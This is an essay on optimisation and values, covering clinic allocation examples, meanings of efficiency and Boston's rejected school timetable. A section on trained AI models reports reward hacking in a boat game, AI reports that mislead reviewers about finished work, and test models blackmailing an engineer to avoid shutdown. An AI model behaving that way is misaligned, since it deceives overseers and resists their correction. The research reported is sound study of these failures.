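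The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, which reason cannot rank against each other. Ruth Chang argues that people can compare such options, but that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either view, no scores fit the manager's judgements. The therapy would need the same score as both the original room and the improved one, so the two rooms would have equal scores, although one is plainly better.

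An engineer who has to score the options will therefore add something that isn't in the manager's reasons. If the therapy gets the higher score, the optimiser will return it as the best option. If the scores are equal, the answer may depend on which option came first in the file.

A sceptic could say that one option really is better and the manager has not found out which. In that case, a best guess would be a reasonable score. That possibility is hard to rule out in any single case, but it is also hard to say what further fact would settle exactly how to weigh a dying person's last weeks against a child's speech. Other philosophers think that "better" is vague in such cases.

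An optimiser can work with an incomplete ranking if it returns every option that nothing else beats. Brown defends this way of understanding "best" with an example. Someone who promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain, and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral, has kept the promise as long as no other sight is more impressive, even if the cathedral and Stonehenge cannot be ranked against each other. Similarly, the clinic may choose either the room or the therapy, and who should make that choice is a separate question.

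### Constraints, lists and "good enough"

A defender of optimisation can reply that moral considerations do not all have to go into one score. A programmer can make "do not kill" a constraint, which holds however many lives a killing would save. The constraint can apply only to the system's own acts. Constraints can also represent a moral dilemma, in which every option breaks at least one of them. The solver then reports that the problem has no solution. People may still have to act, but the software will not have labelled their choice optimal.

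But a constraint gives no reason to do more than the minimum, as with the rent-stabilised flats. How serious this is depends on the duty. Someone who kills nobody has done everything that a duty not to kill requires. But a duty to help the people of South can require more than the 40 appointments reserved for them, and the constraint gives the clinic no reason to offer a 41st. Risk is also a problem, because a rule that allows no chance of killing anyone would forbid driving, and any looser rule needs a number for how much risk is acceptable.

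A constraint also leaves out the reason behind it. Laufer and colleagues imagine a man whose diet forbids food with added sugar. He might want to lose weight, snack less or protest against the sugar industry. The rule allows him a large plate of chips, which is compatible with the protest but not with losing weight.

Another option is to report several objectives side by side. The clinic could treat admissions prevented in North and in South as two objectives and list every division of appointments that no other division beats on both. All 101 ways of sharing out the full 100 appointments would be on the list, since moving an appointment always makes one district worse off. The list avoids setting an exchange rate between the districts, but it excludes only divisions that leave appointments unused.

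Some moral theories have the same structure. Under Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism, an act is permissible if no alternative is better both overall and for everyone except the agent. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Keeping the aspirin is better overall, but giving it away is better for the stranger, so you may do either. An optimiser that maximised total relief would have to keep the aspirin, even though the theory also permits giving it away.

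The program could also stop at a good enough option, which is consistent with the common belief that people do not always have to do what is best. In the clinic, accepting any option that achieves at least 80 per cent of the maximum would allow every division of the 100 appointments, because even sending them all to South achieves that much. The program would return whichever division it found first, and the managers would have to defend the 80 per cent threshold.

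Brown uses a similar rule to show that "good enough" breaks his condition about options keeping their status. Suppose three options produce well-being of 100, 80 and 120. The cutoff is 80 per cent of the highest figure, or 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cutoff falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, although the option worth 100 is still available. Choosing whatever is at the top of a fixed ranking cannot reproduce both verdicts. A program can easily follow the rule, but it is not maximising when it does.

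### Does making a value a target change it?

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, draws on anthropology to make a broader criticism. She accepts optimisation for tasks such as planning routes and allocating resources. But she argues that treating human values as targets assumes a particular view of what values are, one foreign to many traditions, including Confucian ethics and the African philosophy of Ubuntu.

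She argues that optimisation assumes more is always better, while many values have a right amount. Courage, for instance, does not mean taking as many risks as possible. Her claim about optimisation is wrong mathematically, since the objective −(r − 5)² is highest when the level of risk r is exactly 5, and a programmer could replace the 5 with a figure that depends on the situation. It is a fairer criticism of common practice, where people often pick something countable and try to get more of it. The programmer would also need to know the right amount of risk for each situation beforehand, much as with the scores of 1 and 0.

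She also retells James Scott's history of German scientific forestry, which began in the eighteenth century. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced timber trees, and timber production rose. But without undergrowth the soil deteriorated, and after several generations the forests began to die. A defender of optimisation could answer that the foresters maximised the wrong thing, since growing timber for two centuries depends on healthy soil. That seems right, but they did not know enough to write the better objective. A constraint requiring them to leave part of the old forest alone would have protected the soil there without anyone having to understand it.

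Her example of friendship is harder to answer. She argues that a friendship someone pursues for its social usefulness is no longer a friendship. Consequentialists often say their theory is a test of which acts are right, not a method for making decisions. Brown's example is falling asleep, which people do better when they are not aiming at it. This defence does not cover an optimising algorithm, which is a method for making decisions. That would matter much more if a program chose people's friends than it does in the clinic. It hardly matters there, because avoiding a hospital stay is just as good for a patient if a program was aiming at it.

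Schmer-Galunder also worries that setting a target ends discussion of questions that ought to stay open. She cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that people working towards a metric may stop asking what they care about. She supports this claim about behaviour with examples rather than measurements. But managers can revise an objective every year, and they still have much to discuss in a list of 101 divisions.

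Her central claim is true of a single objective, which assumes that all outcomes can be compared on one scale. That assumption is much weaker than utilitarianism, and constraints and lists avoid parts of it. But all of these methods require someone to specify in advance which features of the options matter. Managers who form a view about fairness only after seeing the first allocation could not have specified that view beforehand.

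## Do trained AI models acquire values of their own?

The clinic's managers can read their program's objective, and it determines every allocation. If they change South's figure from 0.08 to 0.12, the next run sends all 100 appointments to South. With a trained model, by contrast, developers use the objective to adjust the model's parameters during training and usually put it aside afterwards. The finished model acts on what it has learned, which can differ from what the developers intended.

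In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score, which rises when a boat hits targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and did not finish the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

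The score was a poor proxy for racing well, much as cost was a poor proxy for medical need. A program can also learn a goal that differs from the one it is rewarded for. Suppose that in training all the targets had been red, and nothing else was. A program that steered towards targets would have earned the same reward as one that steered towards anything red, so training could not have distinguished between them. On a new course with red buoys, only the second program would steer towards the buoys. The clinic's records similarly fitted two different rules about age, although there the data left a prediction undetermined rather than a goal.

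Similar failures are harder to spot in current models, because their work is harder to check. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems writing reports that convince reviewers a task is finished when it isn't. The reports sometimes convinced even reviewers instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. These are one researcher's observations, not a measured rate, but they are what one would expect if training had rewarded work that looked finished.

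### What developers intend, and what researchers measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. Some developers also publish documents describing what they want their models to be like, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), the company wants Claude to have "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". These guiding documents are good evidence of what the developers intended, but someone still has to find out what the models learned.

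Deciding whether trained models acquire values of their own requires some idea of what a value is, and the research is vague about this. Of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues annotated, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in. Typically a person, or another model, picks the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The choice doesn't record the reason for it, which may have been that the answer was honest or that it was shorter. In 87 per cent of the papers the method involved maximising some measure of utility, and 91 per cent did not identify whose values the model was supposed to follow.

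These percentages partly reflect how the researchers found the papers. They started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback and collected others that cited them, so a reliance on preferences is unsurprising. Their annotators gave the same answer 85.5 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 54 per cent on whether it assumed one basic value or many. The complaint about definitions has independent support, though. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers found by a different search, and described them as defining value alignment in diverse and often shallow ways, if they defined it at all.

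### Finding a ranking in a model's choices

The best-known search for values inside models also relied on preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each of 23 language models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the results.

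They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a given point. If x scores one unit more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

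The scores fit well only if the choices are fairly coherent, with few circles such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would form such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' answers did so in fewer than 1 per cent. The researchers could also predict the scores from the models' internal activity. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

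The most disturbing results concerned the exchange rates between lives in different countries. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. In an invented example, if the utility is ln N + 2.3 for one country and ln N for another, one life in the first is worth about ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI intended either result. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

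Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Smart and colleagues reply that developers train models by methods built on the theory of rational choice, so it is unsurprising that the models' answers fit that theory. This might explain why the models' choices are coherent, but not why those choices imply that an American life is worth a tenth of a Japanese one. A more basic problem with Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion is that a system can fit a utility function without having values, like the electrical circuit discussed earlier, which minimises its total power.

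### The answers change with the question

If the scores measure something that belongs to the model, they should not depend much on how a researcher asks the question. Rewording a prompt often makes little difference. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), three paraphrases of each prompt left most results unchanged. But all six models' choices changed substantially when the researchers reordered the multiple-choice options.

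Option order can even affect the apparent result of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinionated texts and measured how far their answers then agreed with particular opinions. Listing the options in reverse usually reversed the effect of changing the mixture. Researchers can't simply subtract a standard correction, because the effect of option order can differ between models. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a test of how much someone weighs other people's gains against their own. Reversing the options made GPT-5.4-Nano look more selfish and GPT-5.4 look less selfish.

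Mazeika's team asked each question in both orders, which stops a preference for "A" from looking like a preference for an outcome but doesn't account for changes in the task around the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same choices to five models in five settings. In one, the model simply had to choose. In the others, it chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. The team collected more than 1.2 million choices.

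The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Saving lives ranked above receiving money in every setting, for example. However, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. The same was true for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

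Exchange rates also varied between settings. Trhlik and colleagues defined the rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their scores. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, while a typical pair of settings differed by a factor of about 1.55. Either difference is large enough to make a single "price of a life" for a model misleading.

Wording and order affect people's moral judgements too, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether they affect models more. A human ghostwriter would also choose differently in a school essay and a video script without changing their own values, because the job is to write what suits the client. Trhlik's team did not try to separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. If the model was ghostwriting in four of the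 settings, it is not obvious that it was expressing its own values in the fifth, plain setting, where its reasoning was formal and hedged, much as in the school essay.

Researchers can avoid artificial choices by studying real conversations. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic analysed 700,000 anonymised conversations and identified more than 3,000 values in Claude's responses. In 2026 Anthropic used 300,000 conversations to reduce this list to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour, so that it could compare models and languages. The method is useful to a company that wants to know what its customers are reading, but it counts the values expressed in responses, and these depend heavily on the request. For example, someone grieving for a parent will get a warmer response than someone checking a proof.

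### Does a preferred outcome motivate the model?

People usually make an effort for things they value. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models and found coherent rankings, which predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

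Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, their entries won 76.8 per cent of the time against entries written without that encouragement.

In one contrary result, entries got worse when winning would fund a harmful cause, and won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. So the consequences of the work can affect its quality. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, which may have taught them to hold back whenever a prompt mentions harm. The rankings from forced choices had no comparable effect, which is a good reason not to read GPT-4o's exchange rates as goals it would work towards.

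### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

A person who is honest only in situations they have rehearsed is not very honest. The same point matters in practice to developers, because they cannot rehearse every situation with a model.

In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing to misbehave in similar situations. Averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the model also discussed the ethics of its actions, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Both sets of examples showed the right action, so the further drop seems to have come from the ethical discussion.

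Examples from a different kind of situation, in which the user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked even better. A small set of them reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent, a level that had taken 28 times as much data resembling the tests. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

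Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations like the tests, and the model then hardly ever blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An assessor who looked only at the blackmail test would have concluded that the model had acquired a value, when it had learned something much narrower.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which one version of a model was trained partway through on documents about well-behaved AIs, and another on documents about badly behaved ones. The two versions scored about the same in realistic tests of chat and independent work. Kutasov and colleagues had found that documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The companies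 used different documents, models and tests, so the results may not conflict. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic research team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both Anthropic statements can be true, because some training carries over surprisingly well and much of it doesn't. Nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen, and Kutasov and colleagues admit they do not fully understand why their best methods work.

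### Embodying, caring and answering to reasons

Whether a trained model has values depends on what having values requires. The philosophers Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that AI can embody moral values because the model that guides an artificial agent's decisions can include representations of values such as fairness and honesty. On van de Poel's account of artefacts, a model would also embody honesty if its developer trained it for honesty and proper use makes it honest.

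There is reasonable evidence for this position. Researchers can read something like a utility score from a model's internal activity, and developers can make a model behave better by training it on a written description of good character. Poor generalisation limits the claim but does not refute it. A model that is honest with customers but dishonest when working alone embodies honesty only in the first setting, so anyone who makes the claim has to say in which settings it holds.

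A more demanding view is that valuing something means caring about it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people who care about something gain when it flourishes and lose when it is harmed. Zhou and Ackerman found that the models they tested worked no harder when an outcome they had ranked highly was at stake, which is evidence against inferring from current models' choices that they care in this sense.

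Blackmail to avoid a shutdown looks more like caring, but Kutasov's team thinks the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If the model cared about its survival, it should not have stopped caring when the AI was called Claude. Experiments of this kind could not show whether a model cares if caring also requires feelings, since a system might act exactly as if it cared and feel nothing.

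Others hold that having values requires being able to recognise reasons for or against an action and to change course accordingly. Smart and colleagues cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training reinforces shallow habits of behaviour and does not give models a genuine capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do. Lindsey's remark about narrow contexts supports his argument, as do the effects of option order, because an answer's position on a list is no reason to choose it.

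The experiment with explanations is the best evidence that models learn more than habits. If they learned only habits, examples of good conduct should have worked about as well with or without the ethical discussion. But text that discusses ethics may just teach a model to produce more such text, which then makes the good action a more likely continuation. A better test would change one fact at a time in unfamiliar cases and check whether the model's decision changed when it should and stayed the same when the fact was morally irrelevant. Humans would not get a perfect score either, so the result would probably be a matter of degree.

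### A stated value does not justify a decision

Suppose the clinic replaces its formula with a language model, which gives South 20 appointments. When asked why, the model replies that it values fairness. This claim about itself may be false. Anthropic trained experimental models on the constitution, and they gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a written account may leave out what affected the decision.

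Even if the claim is true and the model values fairness on any philosopher's definition, South's residents could still ask why fairness means 20 appointments and not 40. If a model consistently and sincerely valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, nobody would accept that as a reason to let ten Americans die, because the value that explained the decision would itself be wrong.

The reply about fairness therefore needs an argument. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, want explanations to include the action the system took, the values it considered and the reasoning behind a trade-off. They also call combining different people's values a normative problem, "not merely an optimization problem". A model could write such an argument, perhaps a good one, but South's residents would still have to judge whether the reasons were sound,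 as they would if one of the managers had written it.

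## What does showing that a decision is efficient leave unanswered?

If a resident of South asks why the district gets no appointments, the clinic's managers may answer that any other division would be less efficient. Economists and managers use "efficient" to mean several different things, and some of those meanings do little to support this answer. It still sounds like a technical finding because, as van Staveren observed in *The ethics of efficiency* (2007), people generally regard efficiency as value-neutral.

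### Four meanings of efficiency

In its everyday sense, efficiency means getting the most output from a given input, or the same output from the least input. *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in the Allocation of Health Resources* gives the example of treating uncomplicated appendicitis with inexpensive drugs instead of surgery, when patients recover just as quickly and as well.

Cost-effectiveness measures the input in money, and this can change which option is more efficient. Suppose an appointment costs $40 in North and $30 in South, where rents are lower. With $4,000, the clinic could hold 100 appointments in North and prevent 10 admissions, or hold 133 in South and prevent about 10.6. North prevents more admissions per appointment, but South prevents more per dollar. Which figure matters to the managers depends on whether they are short of doctors or of money.

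An allocation is Pareto efficient if no party can gain without another losing. If we treat the two districts as the parties, all 101 ways of sharing out the full 100 appointments pass this test, so we cannot use it to choose among them.

Replacing an inefficient allocation with a Pareto-efficient one can also leave some people worse off. Suppose the clinic had been giving each district 45 appointments and wasting 10. Giving all 100 to North would be Pareto efficient, but South would lose its 45. Giving each district five more would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses, but few large reforms meet that standard.

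In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that do have losers. A change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose the clinic moves from 60 appointments for North and 40 for South to 100 for North. This prevents 4 more admissions in North and 3.2 fewer in South. If people in both districts value a prevented admission at $1,000, North could pay South $3,200 and still be $800 better off, so the change passes.

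The decision counts as efficient whether or not North pays South anything. If North pays, South has no complaint about money, but if it doesn't, South has more people in hospital and no compensation.

The test also gives more influence to people with more money. Suppose South's residents are poorer and would accept $500 for a hospital admission, while North's would pay $1,000 to prevent one. Suppose too that an appointment now prevents 0.15 admissions in South and 0.10 in North. Moving one appointment from South to North costs South $75 and gains North $100. The change passes the test even though it sends more people to hospital.

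Defenders of the test reply that governments make many decisions, so people who lose from one will probably gain from others, and taxes can make up the difference. This is reasonable when the decisions vary, but the clinic applies the same formula every year, and the same district loses each time.

### What an efficiency claim takes for granted

Every claim about efficiency compares a result with the resources used to achieve it, so somebody first has to decide what counts as a result. *The importance of values in evidence-based medicine* gives the example of an hour spent with an elderly mother, which is efficient if her child values the little time she has left and inefficient otherwise.

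The managers' full claim is therefore that their division is the best way to prevent admissions with 100 appointments. A burglar could truthfully make the same kind of claim about a route through a house, so the managers still have to defend their aim. They might argue that preventing admissions is an efficient way to keep people healthy, but then someone can ask why health should come before the other things the clinic could do. At some point they have to say that something is worth having for its own sake, or that the right people chose it, and neither is a claim about efficiency.

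A resident of South could accept the aim of preventing the most admissions and still object to the shares, because that aim concerns only the total and the resident may also want to see a doctor.

Each group's share can change a good deal even when the rule stays the same. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that when an agency serves people strictly in order of priority, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. Suppose 200 people want appointments, 100 from each district, and the clinic puts 50 of them in its top category, 45 from North and 5 from South. With 100 appointments, it serves all 50 and draws lots among the other 150, so about 63 people from North and 37 from South get appointments. If a budget cut leaves only 50 appointments, 45 go to North and 5 to South. Before the cut, a patient from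 North was about 1.7 times as likely to get an appointment as a patient from South, and after it, nine times as likely. The managers could truthfully say that the clinic was still serving the highest-priority patients first.

Efficiency also does not give anyone the authority to decide. If a stranger broke into the clinic's computer and carried out the managers' allocation, the result would be just as efficient, but nobody would think the stranger was entitled to do it. The managers' entitlement must come from something else, such as the law or the body that appointed them.

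A utilitarian could consistently reply that if the aim is everyone's total welfare, the most efficient decision is the right one, and that questions about shares and authority are about what raises the total. But then utilitarianism justifies the decision, and that moral theory needs its own defence. The clinic's program also counts only admissions, which are a small part of anyone's welfare.

### Weber and Habermas on technical reasoning

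In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber drew the classic distinction between instrumentally rational and value-rational action. People act in an instrumentally rational way when they weigh means, ends and side effects to get what they want. They act in a value-rational way when they do something because they believe it is right in itself, whatever its prospects of success. A manager who reserves 40 appointments for South because every district has a claim to a doctor is being value-rational, and showing that this is less efficient does not expose a mistake in the manager's reasoning.

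In his lecture "Science as a Vocation", Weber used medicine as an example. Doctors know how to keep a patient alive, but medicine as a science does not address whether, or when, life is worth living. Weber thought experts could still inform debates about ends, by showing that an aim is out of reach, that it conflicts with another aim, or that it would require giving up more than its supporters thought. The clinic's shadow price is this kind of information, and a manager might reasonably give up the reservation after seeing it.

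Weber doubted that reason could settle conflicts between people's deepest values. His view suggests that politicians should choose the goals and experts should find the best means. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas criticised this arrangement in essays of the 1960s, collected in English as *Toward a Rational Society*. He was even more critical of technocracy, in which experts leave politicians with almost nothing to choose. Habermas thought modern governments were turning questions about how people want to live together into technical problems for specialists, leaving citizens with nothing to discuss. He preferred a discussion that included the public, in which people revise their aims as they learn what is possible and experts investigate the possibilities people care about.

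Some political discussions cannot start until somebody has done the technical work, so Habermas's criticism is easy to overstate. People in Boston had talked for decades about changing school hours. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the bus system was so complicated that nobody could calculate what a change would cost, so the city did not even consider one.

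### Efficiency as a moral reason

Reserving 40 appointments for South means 0.8 more hospital admissions. If 1,000 clinics did the same, there would be 800 more admissions. Nobody could name these patients in advance, but they would be as real as the South residents who got to see a doctor. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* describes a moral duty to use scarce health resources efficiently, partly because doing so brings greater benefit to more people. *Utilitarianism and the ethical foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis in resource allocation* argues that efficiency in promoting life and health is itself a valid ethical standard.

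This seems right, so critics of the clinic's program who prefer a less efficient division should also be able to defend it to the people who will end up in hospital because of it. But the argument works only if the efficiency is in producing something good and the calculation includes everything important that people put in and get out.

Mitchell, Cribb and colleagues (2024), in *Making ends meet*, use a healthcare case study to argue that people who assess efficiency cannot avoid value-laden judgements about how a human system works. Personal and emotional resources are crucial to such a system, but assessors often discount them in favour of money spent and procedures completed. Suppose a clinic cuts each appointment from 15 minutes to 10, so that each doctor sees six patients an hour instead of four. Some patients will leave before mentioning what worried them most, relatives will have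 to explain the treatment at home, and the staff may be exhausted by evening. A manager who counts only appointments and salaries will call the change efficient, but a patient's daughter who has to take an afternoon off work may not.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore agree with efficiency's defenders that efficiency is an ethical value, but they don't think analysts can measure it first and leave the moral discussion for later.

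### Boston's school timetable

In 2016 Boston's public schools spent $120 million taking nearly 30,000 pupils to school, more than a tenth of their budget. Each bus served several schools, so the schools had to stagger their opening times at roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Nearly three-quarters of secondary pupils started at or before 8 a.m., which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m., when it could be dark on the way home.

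The district held a contest in 2017 for algorithms to plan bus routes and school hours. Dimitris Bertsimas and two doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won. Their program looked for a timetable that would hold down transport costs, start high schools later, get young children home earlier, accommodate pupils with special needs and spread the popular hours more equally between racial groups. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that the program took about half an hour to search an astronomical number of possible timetables.

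The school committee approved the plan on 6 December 2017. It was due to take effect the following autumn and would have changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27 to over 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33 to 15 per cent. The plan could have saved up to $15 million a year, according to The Regulatory Review.

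Families saw their own schools' new hours the next day. Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier. An online petition against the plan gathered more than 8,000 signatures, and over 80 people signed up to speak against it at a school committee meeting. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and five city councillors also opposed it. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. In a letter quoted in Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*, he wrote that it achieved the district's academic goal but had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the team's new bus routes, which took about 50 buses off the road and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

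### What the families objected to

Some families objected to the district's aims, or to what it had left out. A 7:15 start meant that small children would be waiting for a bus at 6:30. Besides this disagreement about values, there was a gap in the evidence. Chang had cited an "abundance of research" in favour of starting elementary schools earlier, but GBH (2017), a public broadcaster, reported that he and committee members acknowledged there was little research on the educational effects of such early starts.

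Parents also pointed out that somebody would have to look after children who finished before 2 p.m. One elementary school charged $325 a month for after-school care. At that price, care for about 4,600 children over a ten-month school year would have cost families $15 million, as much as the district hoped to save. The comparison is rough, since some families would have needed less care in the mornings and others already paid for afternoons. But it shows how a saving for the school district could create a cost for families that the district's budget leaves out, which is the kind of omission that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

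One of the plan's aims was equality between racial groups, which can be measured in different ways. The Regulatory Review reports that, across all ages, around 54 per cent of pupils in each major group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., whereas no group had more than 39 per cent before the plan. In elementary schools, Chang told the committee, 10 per cent of white pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31 per cent of Black and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of every group would have started that early. The district would have closed the gap by making many more young children start early, including Black and Latino children.

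The NAACP objected that equal hours would still burden families unequally. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed shifts, so a school day ending at 1:55 would be harder for them to manage. Ito later wrote that nearly all the protesters in a photograph the MIT team showed him were white, in a school system where about 15 per cent of families are white. He also wrote that people would have preferred the new timetable overall if they had understood its aims. He may be right about many of them, but someone who understood the aims could still make the NAACP's objection.

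Other people objected mainly to the disruption. A family might have been content with a 7:15 start if the school had always had one and they had arranged their jobs around it. The district knew that stability mattered to people, because administrators told the committee that other goals had taken priority over "minimizing overall change in the system". Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said no school's hours should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The MIT team could have added that limit to the program as a constraint. Equality would then have improved more slowly or by less, because the old hours were unequal.

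Other complaints concerned how the district had decided. It held 17 community meetings and received more than 10,000 survey responses, in which most people favoured a start between 8 and 8:30. But officials had asked about preferences in general, and families had no chance to try the program or see the trade-offs each preference involved. One father called the announcement "a fait accompli" in WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). His daughter attended the Henderson School, which teaches many children with serious medical needs and would have opened 75 minutes earlier. The district had promised to make exceptions for such schools. It suggested ways for families to cope, including after-school programmes and transfers, but did not suggest recalculating a single school's hours.

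The complaints need different remedies. Rerunning the program with Wu's constraint would have prevented much of the disruption, but if officials had done it in private, the father would have had the same complaint about the process. A fair process might still have produced a timetable that some families found unbearable.

It is hard to say which complaint made the plan fail, because they all arrived within two weeks. In the letter, Chang blamed disruption. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) write in *Let's Have a Conversation* that the plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded. This is partly the judgement of someone who built the plan, since Martin was on the MIT team. The Regulatory Review criticises the process but acknowledges that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however officials had explained it.

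Delarue and Martin later took a different approach in San Francisco, together with Zhen Lian. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, their account of the project, reports that the district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. The researchers used a simpler estimate of transport costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from half an hour to tens of seconds, so officials could tick conditions in a spreadsheet, look at the result and try again. Delarue told UVA Darden, his business school, that the aim was to find schedules that were "good enough", not necessarily the best. In a survey a year later, most of the elementary school parents and staff who responded approved.

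The comparison with Boston is limited because a state law required San Francisco to start its high schools later, and because its schools were reopening after the pandemic had already disrupted families' routines. The method is close to the exchange between experts and politicians that Habermas wanted, although officials used the spreadsheet and the public had a smaller role than he would have liked.

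Drossman and colleagues have since tested whether a chatbot could take over the researchers' side of this exchange. They had language models play principals, parents and other stakeholders in a simplified version of the San Francisco problem, with 10 schools and 59,049 possible timetables. Each simulated stakeholder had a hidden formula for scoring timetables. After a full conversation, the chatbot found the stakeholder's best timetable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent after a single exchange. This is good evidence that users of such tools should expect to go back and forth. But the researchers fixed each formula before the conversation began, so the experiment measured how well a chatbot can discover an existing aim. A real parent who sees a proposed 7:15 start may change their mind about what to aim for.

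### When "optimal" takes the place of a reason

Laufer and colleagues warn that treating the word "optimal" as a justification is a category error. To optimise is to choose something for the sake of a goal. Sometimes the context makes clear what is being chosen and for what goal, but a politician who promises "an optimal economic policy" has named no goal, so nobody can tell whether the policy is desirable. Laufer and colleagues think the error is most serious in areas such as university admissions, criminal sentencing and city planning, where people disagree about the goals. It would have been fair to ask "Optimal for whom, and at what?" at the school committee's meeting.

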